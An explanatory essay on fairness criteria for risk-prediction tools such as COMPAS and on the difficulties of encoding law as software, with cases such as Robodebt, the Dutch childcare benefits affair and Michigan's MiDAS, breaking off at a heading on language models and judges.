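Guidelines limit the sentences judges can give, but judges still have to predict how defendants will behave, especially when deciding whom to release before trial. Many American courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a new offence. If a formula could define fairness, a court could test the software once and then rely on it. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several formulas, each of which seems fair on its own, but they have proved that no method of prediction can satisfy all the formulas outside a few special cases.

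### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the program turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they would reoffend. The county used the scores mainly to decide who should wait for trial in jail. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with people's records over the two years after they were scored. Their report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts a score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk and a new arrest in that period as reoffending.

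| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a flag. Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row. About six in ten flagged people reoffended whether they were Black or white, so a flag meant much the same thing to a judge in either case. Statisticians call this *predictive parity*. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly *calibrated*, which means that among people with the same score, the same share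 reoffended in each group. ProPublica answered that the program looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in error rates even at cut-offs above 5, the value that some critics thought was too low. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found a mistake in the data. The journalists had left out people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still held.

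### Why the false positive rates differed

Both sides had described the program correctly, and Chouldechova proved that their findings were connected. Her proof uses four quantities:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The *hit rate*, h, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- The *predictive value*, v, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

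In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool flags hpN of them. These correct flags are a fraction v of all the flags, so the number of wrong flags is hpN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

> false positive rate = h × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If two groups have the same hit rate and predictive value but different base rates, the last term differs, so their false positive rates must also differ (unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly). Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group.

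| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (base rate 50%) | 300 (base rate 30%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 (hit rate 70%) | 210 (hit rate 70%) |
| All people flagged | 500 (predictive value 70%) | 300 (predictive value 70%) |
| People flagged wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

Harmless people in group A are flagged at more than twice the rate of harmless people in group B. The designer can equalise these false positive rates only by making something else unequal.

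| | False positive rate | Hit rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool alone | A 30%, B 13% | 70% in both | 70% in both |
| Flag another 120 harmless people in B | 30% in both | 70% in both | A 70%, B 50% |
| Cancel four in seven of A's flags at random | 13% in both | A 30%, B 70% | 70% in both |

Flagging more people in B hurts 120 people and helps nobody in A. Cancelling flags in A spares 86 people who won't reoffend, but also 200 who will. Any adjustment, even a less crude one, has to break at least one of the three equalities.

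The same formula shows that base rates, Northpointe's explanation, account for most of the gap in Broward County but not all of it. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. If hit rates and predictive values had been equal, the Black false positive rate would therefore also have been 1.63 times the white one. It was 1.91 times as high, because the program also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%).

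### A theorem with two exceptions

Chouldechova's result is about tools that either flag a person or don't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 40%, 40% reoffend.
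- *Balance for the negative class*: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate.

The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a score meets all three conditions. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate, so

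> p = py + (1 − p)x

So x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y. With a base rate of 30%, x must equal three-sevenths of 1 − y. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, so every harmless person scores 0% and every reoffender scores 100%.

If the base rates are equal, we can satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score. That score would be useless to a judge, but more informative scores may also meet the conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that near misses don't help much in principle, because a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

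Hiding people's race from the software doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers procedures that can't see which group a person belongs to. Replacing the software with a judge doesn't avoid it either, because a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe ones is making predictions, and the same arithmetic applies to them. The theorem is stronger than the results about voting courts, which show only that a court may run into trouble, because it shows that the problem is certain to arise unless one of the two exceptions holds.

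### Are the base rates real?

Crime can't realistically be predicted perfectly, so the theorem can be avoided only if the groups have equal base rates. The base rates in the COMPAS data are arrest rates, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that arrests are a biased measure of crime. It cites US figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

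In an invented example, 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, but the police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and 50% of those in group B. Court records then show base rates of 24% and 15%, although the true rate is 30% in both. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 300 offenders in each group. According to the records, it would have wrongly flagged 60 of the 760 people in A with no recorded offence (8%) and 150 of the 850 in B (18%). It would look inaccurate and biased against the group whose offenders the police miss more often.

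Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this kind of reasoning against the common claim that fairness reduces accuracy and therefore public safety. They trained models on the COMPAS data and adjusted one of them until it classified nearly the same share of each group as high risk. By the usual measure, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. But that measure is based on how well a model predicts whom the police will arrest. A model that departs from biased records may predict arrests less accurately without predicting crime less accurately, and it might even predict crime better.

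This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how much is lost by making a tool fair, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost. As they acknowledge, reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Nobody can therefore work out how far the true base rates differ, or which model is more accurate. They also object that officials deciding on bail or parole care mainly about violent crime, while COMPAS predicts any new offence. A tool could predict only violent crime, but this is harder. ProPublica found that COMPAS's separate predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20% of the time.

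Even accurate records would not remove every gap. Than points out in *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) that a small group gives a model few examples to learn from, and that a simple model may be unable to represent one group's patterns even with plenty of good data.

### Changing how people behave

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question a different assumption, that people behave the same way whatever rule they face. If a rule can change behaviour, it may be able to equalise the base rates.

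Suppose a tax office gives quick refunds to people whose returns pass a check for honesty. In both group A and group B, honest returns pass 80% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. A quick refund is worth €100, so being honest is worth €50, because it raises the chance of a quick refund by 50 percentage points. People will be honest if honesty costs them less than that, which is true of 70% of group A. Honesty costs more in group B, perhaps because their income is harder to document, and 70% will be honest only if honesty is worth €80. The office can therefore make a quick refund worth €160 to people in group B. Both groups will then be equally honest, and the check will have the same error rates and the same predictive value in each.

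But the office now pays people different rewards for passing the same check. Penn and Patty proved that it can always meet both statistical criteria this way, and that it must use unequal rewards if compliance is consistently more costly for one group. In some other cases, equal rewards are enough.

Whether unequal rewards are acceptable depends on the setting. Many countries scale fines to income, and means-tested benefits also depend on people's circumstances. A court that kept one race in jail longer than another for the same risk score would be much harder to defend. The model also assumes that people can anticipate the rule and change their behaviour. This is reasonable for taxes, but not for decisions based on past behaviour, such as those that use a criminal record.

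### Settling for nearly fair

Most people who worry about unfairness worry more about a large gap than a small one. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore measure how far a tool departs from each criterion instead of asking only whether it passes. They assume that the scores are right on average for the population as a whole. A weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the imbalances between them then equals what they call the *total unfairness budget*:

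> budget = average squared error × (A's share of reoffenders − A's share of everyone else)

In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, suppose the tool gives flagged people a score of 70% and unflagged people 20%, matching the shares who reoffend in the two groups combined. The average squared error is 0.18. Group A contains 62.5% of the people who reoffend and 41.7% of those who don't, so the budget is 0.18 × (0.625 − 0.417), or 0.0375. The gap in false positives accounts for only a third of it. The rest arises because 30% of unflagged people in A reoffend, compared with 13% in B, a difference that predictive parity doesn't cover.

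If a designer makes the tool fairer in one respect without making it more accurate, it becomes less fair in another. Greater accuracy reduces the total unfairness. If the hit rate and the predictive value in the example both rose from 70% to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 4%, and the gap between them would shrink from 17 percentage points to 6. However, in this total, unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so a low total doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

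Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a practical compromise. The designer minimises the total harm from the tool's mistakes while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. This is easier to achieve than exactly equal rates and can make the tool more accurate. The designer must also state how bad each kind of mistake is.

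The weight given to each kind of error can matter more than the choice of fairness criterion. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. At a ratio of 2.6, it makes sense to flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending, but at 15 the threshold falls to about 6%, which would mean flagging a great many people in every group who would not reoffend.

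### Would a longer checklist help?

Each criterion misses some kind of unfairness, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist a regulator could write would catch every kind.

Suppose a lender checks that two groups of applicants have the same average income. One group might still contain more very rich and very poor people, so the lender also checks the spread of incomes. The groups might then differ in some finer detail of the distribution, and so on. Matsui Smola and Smola generalize this by representing the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow in one direction, and the tool passes if the arrow doesn't extend in that direction. Any finite number of checks leaves some directions unchecked, and the arrow may point along one of them. Unlike the earlier theorems,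 this holds even if the base rates are equal.

The proof defines fairness very strictly, requiring the two groups' data to have exactly the same distribution. If a court recorded defendants' shoe sizes, two groups whose sizes differed slightly would fail this test, though nobody would call that an injustice. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short checklist that covers every difference that matters. Matsui Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting. They suggest that a court might care most about making mistakes at the same rate for each group, while an employer might care more about selecting the same share of applicants from each. Their experiments also suggest that a short list can be effective. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure after the tool had met only the two best criteria.

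A more ordinary problem is that there are many groups to check. A survey might list 6 religions, 7 races and 20 countries of origin, which makes 840 combinations. Dividing a county's 7,214 defendants among them would leave fewer than nine people in each on average, so a gap in error rates could easily be due to chance.

### Treating similar people similarly

All of these formulas compare groups, but a defendant may care more about how the court treated someone in a similar position. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and four other computer scientists proposed a definition now called *individual fairness*, which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. It needs a distance that measures how different any two people are for the purpose of the decision. Their probabilities of each outcome can differ by no more than that distance. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of going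 to jail, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

This definition conflicts with fixed cut-offs. A county that jails everyone who scores 5 and releases everyone who scores 4 treats very similar people in opposite ways. To avoid that, it would have to raise the chance of jail gradually as the score rises, and decide the cases in the middle by lottery. But then two identical defendants, each with a 50% chance of jail, might get different outcomes. The lottery satisfies the formula, but most people would say it doesn't treat like cases alike.

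The harder problem is deciding how to measure difference. Hart's question of which likenesses count must here be answered with a number. Suppose two nineteen-year-olds have done the same things, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and has two arrests. They are far apart on a measure that includes arrests and identical on one that leaves them out. Somebody has to choose between these measures before the formula can be used to assess fairness.

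Ignoring group membership doesn't guarantee fairness. Dwork and her colleagues gave an example in which the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering, while the most talented people in the general population go into finance. An employer who looks for talent by choosing people with a finance background, regardless of group, will hire the less talented members of the minority.

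Individual fairness can also conflict with equal error rates. Wu and colleagues explain that a court treats people with the same risk score alike if it uses one cut-off for everyone. But if it uses different cut-offs to bring racial groups' error rates closer together, two people with the same score may get different decisions because of their race. They also cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's objection that a tool can satisfy individual fairness by giving everyone the same outcome, which a county could do by jailing every defendant.

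### Choosing between the formulas

Group criteria also permit absurd tools. If a tool gives everyone in group A a score of 50% and everyone in group B a score of 30%, the scores are perfectly calibrated as long as they match each group's actual reoffending rate. But if the county jails everyone who scores above 40%, it will jail all of group A and release all of group B. A coin toss has equal error rates across groups, since it flags half of the harmless people and half of the reoffenders in each, but its flags don't help predict who will reoffend. Passing one of these tests is therefore not enough to make a tool fair. It is harder to say whether failing one makes a tool unfair.

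The case for calibration is that without it, the same score corresponds to different risks of reoffending in different groups. If 40% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with the same score reoffended, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat them differently by race. The case for equal false positive rates is that people who were never going to reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of jail, and their group shouldn't increase that risk.

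Defenders of COMPAS have a reasonable answer to this second argument. Suppose a tool looks only at previous arrests and flags anyone with three or more. It will flag a harmless Black defendant and a harmless white defendant if each has three arrests. The false positive rates differ only because a larger share of harmless Black defendants have three or more arrests, so the tool still treats people with the same record alike. But this answer depends on arrests being a fair basis for comparison. If the police stop Black people more readily, a harmless Black defendant may have three arrests for conduct that would have given a white defendant only one. A difference in false positive rates is a good reason to investigate whether this has happened, though it doesn't prove that it has.

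What happens to people after they are flagged also matters. If a flag leads to jail, the harmless people whom the tool flags suffer for its mistakes. If it leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, the people whom the tool misses may have the stronger complaint. The same scores, with the same gaps, could therefore be acceptable for one purpose and not for the other. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation about which condition to give up.

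There is a strong case for giving false positives a lot of weight in decisions about jail before trial, since the law presumes these defendants innocent. But in the worked example, sparing 86 harmless people in group A by cancelling flags also meant releasing 200 who would reoffend, and many of their victims might belong to group A too. Whether that exchange is right depends partly on how serious the new offences are and how long people would spend in jail, which are questions better statistics can answer. It also depends on the moral question of how much harm a county may impose on harmless people to protect others.

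## What happens when legal rules are turned into software?

Much government software applies written rules, rather than making predictions, to calculate a tax bill or decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Such a program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, which few judges could promise. But it treats people as the law requires only if someone has translated the law into code correctly.

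### The British Nationality Act in logic

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the project in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there. In simplified notation, the part about citizen parents looks like this:

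```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X)
    and birth_date(X, D)
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and parent(Z, X)
    and citizen_on(Z, D)
```

X can be any person, Z any parent and D any date. The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it tries to establish each condition in turn, and asks the user for any fact its other rules don't supply. It can also list the rules it used. By the end of 1983, about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the team estimated that the whole act would need about 500.

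Later sections of the act kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. Under one section, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but under another, children become legitimate when their parents marry. So the team had to replace "Z is a parent of X" with "Z is a parent of X on a certain date" in every rule that mentioned parents. They left vague conditions for the user to judge, so the program might answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the act gave a minister discretion, they added a second rule that applied only if the minister chose to use it.

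A section about abandoned babies was harder to program. If someone finds a newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom, the act presumes, "unless the contrary is shown", that the baby was born there to a parent who qualifies. The team used the programming language Prolog, which normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It therefore concludes that the baby has none, treats this as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament wanted. The team fixed this by letting the program refuse only after the user had identified both parents and confirmed that neither qualified.

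The legal scholar Philip Leith attacked the whole approach in 1986. His main objection, which he repeats in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010), is that law has no agreed core of rules for a programmer to copy. Opposing lawyers argue for different readings of the rules, and the result also depends on evidence, procedure and the judge. Leith imagined two litigants in court, each waving a printout from their own program that declared them the winner. Barristers he and his colleague John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules.

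Barristers, like judges, mostly see the harder cases, so their experience doesn't show that the law on citizenship by birth is usually unclear. Sergot and colleagues had also said plainly that they were applying rules mechanically and not simulating legal reasoning. Leith's objection is stronger against claims that some of them made elsewhere. Robert Kowalski, a member of the team, had written in 1980 that logic was the only suitable language for representing information. Leith also identified a real danger in translating statutes into code, because whoever writes the code has to choose one reading of the statute, and people who use the program later may not know there was a choice.

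### Different teams, different programs

Several governments and research groups now maintain software versions of tax and benefit law, an approach known as *rules as code*. One of its main tools is Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021. Catala uses a relative of defeasible logic, so the code can keep rules and exceptions separate, as the statute does, and a lawyer can compare the code with the statute. Its designers used it for parts of the American tax code and for French family benefits.

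Translating a statute this carefully can reveal mistakes. Bae (2026) recounts in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that the Catala version of the family benefit rules matched the official calculator and showed that another program, OpenFisca, had left out a rule. Work on French housing benefits also found many small interpretive choices that the text had left open.

Programmers working separately may make such choices differently, even for a rule as simple as a speed limit. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to issue speeding tickets, using sensor readings from the same hour-long drive. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who speeds for five minutes could get one ticket or 300. Legislators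 had not needed to specify how many, because a police officer normally stops a driver once. The car also crept over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit, which an officer would probably have ignored.

Experienced coders disagree too. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which three of them encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. Their programs might still have decided cases the same way, since two programmers can write the same test differently.

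*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence of wrong answers. The researchers asked 15 small teams to turn an excerpt from American bankruptcy law into a program that gives advice. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud and child support, as well as some student debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts consider each debt separately. Several teams missed this and concluded that a fraudster could escape all his debts by taking out a student loan. Two programmers noticed that this seemed wrong but thought it was what the text said.

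Courts also disagree about what "undue hardship" means. In most of the country, the debtor must prove three things, including a good-faith effort to repay, while in some states judges weigh all the circumstances. A program would therefore have to account for where the debtor lives. Most of the finished programs gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, and their makers didn't notice the errors. Having a law student on six of the teams did not solve the problem. The participants were students and recent graduates with a few hours to spend, so an established tax software company would presumably do better. Still, the computer scientists spent a median of only seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students.

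### Language models as translators

Language models can now do this translation in minutes. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python, and nearly all the code ran. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that better models could eventually convert entire legal systems into logic. But code can run without errors even if it misstates the law, so researchers have had to find other tests.

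One way to test a program that a language model has written from a legal text is to compare it with an expert's version. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) does this for 95 decision models from Dutch planning law. When the language model was told which inputs and outputs to use, its programs were 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the expert versions. But programs with similar structures can still reach different decisions, because changing a single "and" to "or" can reverse the result.

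Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, looked for cases in which programs encoding the same law give different results. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no questions, one tree per provision. For each pair of trees encoding the same provision, software matched the questions they had in common and searched for every combination of answers that would lead to different results. Of the 304 pairs that shared enough questions for a useful comparison, only about half always gave the same result.

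Some of the disagreements came from plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a court can strike down an unfair contract term only if the business and the customer did not negotiate it individually. One model's rule also required the business to have drafted the term in advance, which would let a gym keep an unfair clause its manager made up on the spot. Other disagreements were about the law itself. The EU's AI Act bans some systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models produced rules that allowed such a system for police use, and four produced rules that banned it. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read the exception differently.

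The method can't detect an error that all the models share, so Bae compared programs with records made by other people. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized firms, and listed firms state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements and hand-wrote a program that applies the law. Its results matched the firms' statements 89% of the time. Language models then wrote their own versions of the program.

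| What Gemini 3.8 Flash received | Agreement with Bae's program | Agreement with the firms |
|---|---|---|
| No legal text | 94% | 87% |
| Exactly the provisions it needed | 99% | 89% |

Supplying the law improved the results by five percentage points when they were judged against Bae's program, but by only about two when they were judged against the firms' statements. Part of the apparent improvement in applying the law was therefore closer agreement with Bae's program. The firms' statements may also be wrong, since the firms assess themselves, and many of the remaining disagreements probably arose because Bae had no data on who owned the firms.

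The records also provided evidence on a question that no court had settled. When stricter limits took effect in 2015, a transitional provision let existing small firms keep their status until March 2018. It was unclear whether firms that were still too large could then claim a further three years. In 130 of the 189 statements where the answer mattered, the firm acted as if it could not. Bae had chosen the same reading, and a practising lawyer agreed with it. But a tester who favoured the other reading would have found no fault in a program based on that reading.

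### Robodebt

Software can harm the people it assesses by misstating the law, by applying a harsh law correctly, or by leaving nobody able to make exceptions. Better testing can help only with the first of these problems, and the best-known failures involved more than one.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only totals for longer periods, often a full year. The scheme divided those totals evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. In a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

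| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimed | None | Full rate |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$200 |

She reported her earnings truthfully and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if she hid A$500 a fortnight while claiming, and creates a false debt of 13 × A$200, or A$2,600. In many cases the government added a 10% recovery fee.

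Previously, officials who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the mismatch, sometimes years after leaving the job. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the scheme used the average. Like the first attempt to encode the rule about abandoned babies, it treated missing information as proof against the person the law was meant to protect.

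The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 after finding that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

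The main cause was code that misstated the law. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead anyway. Escher and colleagues cite research attributing this to a wish to be tough on welfare and save money. Because the law did not require the false debts, a more merciful official would have needed only the power to apply it properly, not an exception to it. A tribunal did apply it properly for some people. Terry Carney, one of its members, ruled in 2017 that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so people who challenged their debts could escape them while others in the same position paid.

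### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the state paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000. A mother with receipts for €1,500 of her €2,000 share would have had to repay all €10,000. If the benefit had been proportional to the costs she could prove, she would have repaid about €417.

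The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. In this affair, then, the authority mainly applied a harsh rule as the courts then understood it, although the later ruling suggests that the statute never required such harshness.

Software influenced who suffered from the rule. The tax authority used a program to select applications for closer checks, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Fair selection would have spread the checks more evenly, but a parent with incomplete receipts would still have lost the whole year's benefit.

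There was also no effective way to make exceptions. The law on these benefits had no general hardship clause until 2020. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it to compensate a group of parents, but it did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

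### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's account of their work differed from an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over fortnights.

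Fraud requires intent, and an unread message is not evidence of intent, so the code misstated the law. The law was also harsh, allowing a penalty of four times the amount at issue. A claimant accused of fraudulently obtaining $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The legislature had chosen this penalty for people who committed fraud, and it multiplied the harm when the code wrongly accused someone who had merely missed a message.

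The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and concluded that 85% were wrong in the 40,195 cases MiDAS had decided alone, and 44% were wrong in another 22,589 cases where people had taken some part. It stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed victims to sue the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

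Staff who could make exceptions might have spared some claimants, but only if they had noticed that something was wrong. Based on the figures, human involvement seems to have helped, but we can't tell how much because the cases that staff handled may have differed from the rest.

### Why tax calculation works better

Governments calculate income tax automatically for millions of people with much less trouble. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the tax authority calculates each bill with a program written in a language it designed in 1990. The program is fragile, so researchers are helping the authority replace the technology behind it. Bae reports that the researchers' version passed all 476 usable tests the authority's lawyers had written for the 2018 rules.

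Most of this work is arithmetic on figures that employers and banks report and that taxpayers can check. Several organisations write their own calculators, so a mistake in one is likely to show up when somebody compares the results. Taxpayers usually get an itemised bill that they can correct without first answering an accusation of fraud. The data also fit the law, because an annual tax depends on annual earnings. Robodebt went wrong by using similar figures for a benefit that depended on each fortnight's earnings.

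Even a routine tax calculation can go wrong if a program uses the wrong year's rules. The US tax authority publishes new thresholds each autumn for the following year, so a program that always uses the latest document may apply next year's figures to this year's income. In Bae's test with invented tax returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% in half of the returns.

The arithmetic also helps less when a rule contains a standard. German hospitals may normally perform certain operations only if they expect to do a minimum number of them. A program can compare a hospital's figures with the minimum, but insurers may also reject the hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still allowed to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64% over the four years Bae studied. Code based on the insurers'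 past practice might therefore be out of date the next year.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision is authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

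The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover its scoring because it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This stops companies from avoiding Article 22 just by leaving the final decision to someone else, although the ruling may not apply if the lender gives real weight to other information.

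The AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits, judge creditworthiness or help courts apply the law. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data and keep records. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise the temptation to rely on it too much, and override it. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

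Even then, the act may not cover some of these programs. According to its preamble, it does not apply to systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so a program that divided annual income by 26 for an EU government would probably not count as an "AI system". Article 22 has no such limit, but it applies only to solely automated decisions. A government can therefore avoid it by having an official review each case, as long as the review is more than a formality.

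### Do reviewers catch the errors?

People often fail to notice a machine's mistakes. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% of the same events for students without an aid. Psychologists call this excessive reliance on machines *automation bias*.

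Officials may not have much chance to disagree, either. From 2014 Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The clerks were often short of time and had little reason to second-guess the program, so the low rate doesn't show that it was almost always right. Ben Green, who also worked on the bankruptcy experiment, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required.

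Whether review helps also depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a program's errors but wrongly reverses 4% of its correct decisions. If the program makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer will correct 300 of them but add 380 new ones, raising the total to 580. If it makes 8,500 errors, about the same rate as MiDAS, the same reviewer will reduce them to 3,460. Reviewing every case can therefore add more errors than it removes when the program is already accurate.

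Some reviewers do better than this. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, who proved one of the theorems about fairness, looked at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program gave staff a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could check the score against details of the allegation and the family's records. A clerk in Michigan who saw only that a claimant had not answered a questionnaire had much less information.

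## Do language models apply the law more consistently than judges?

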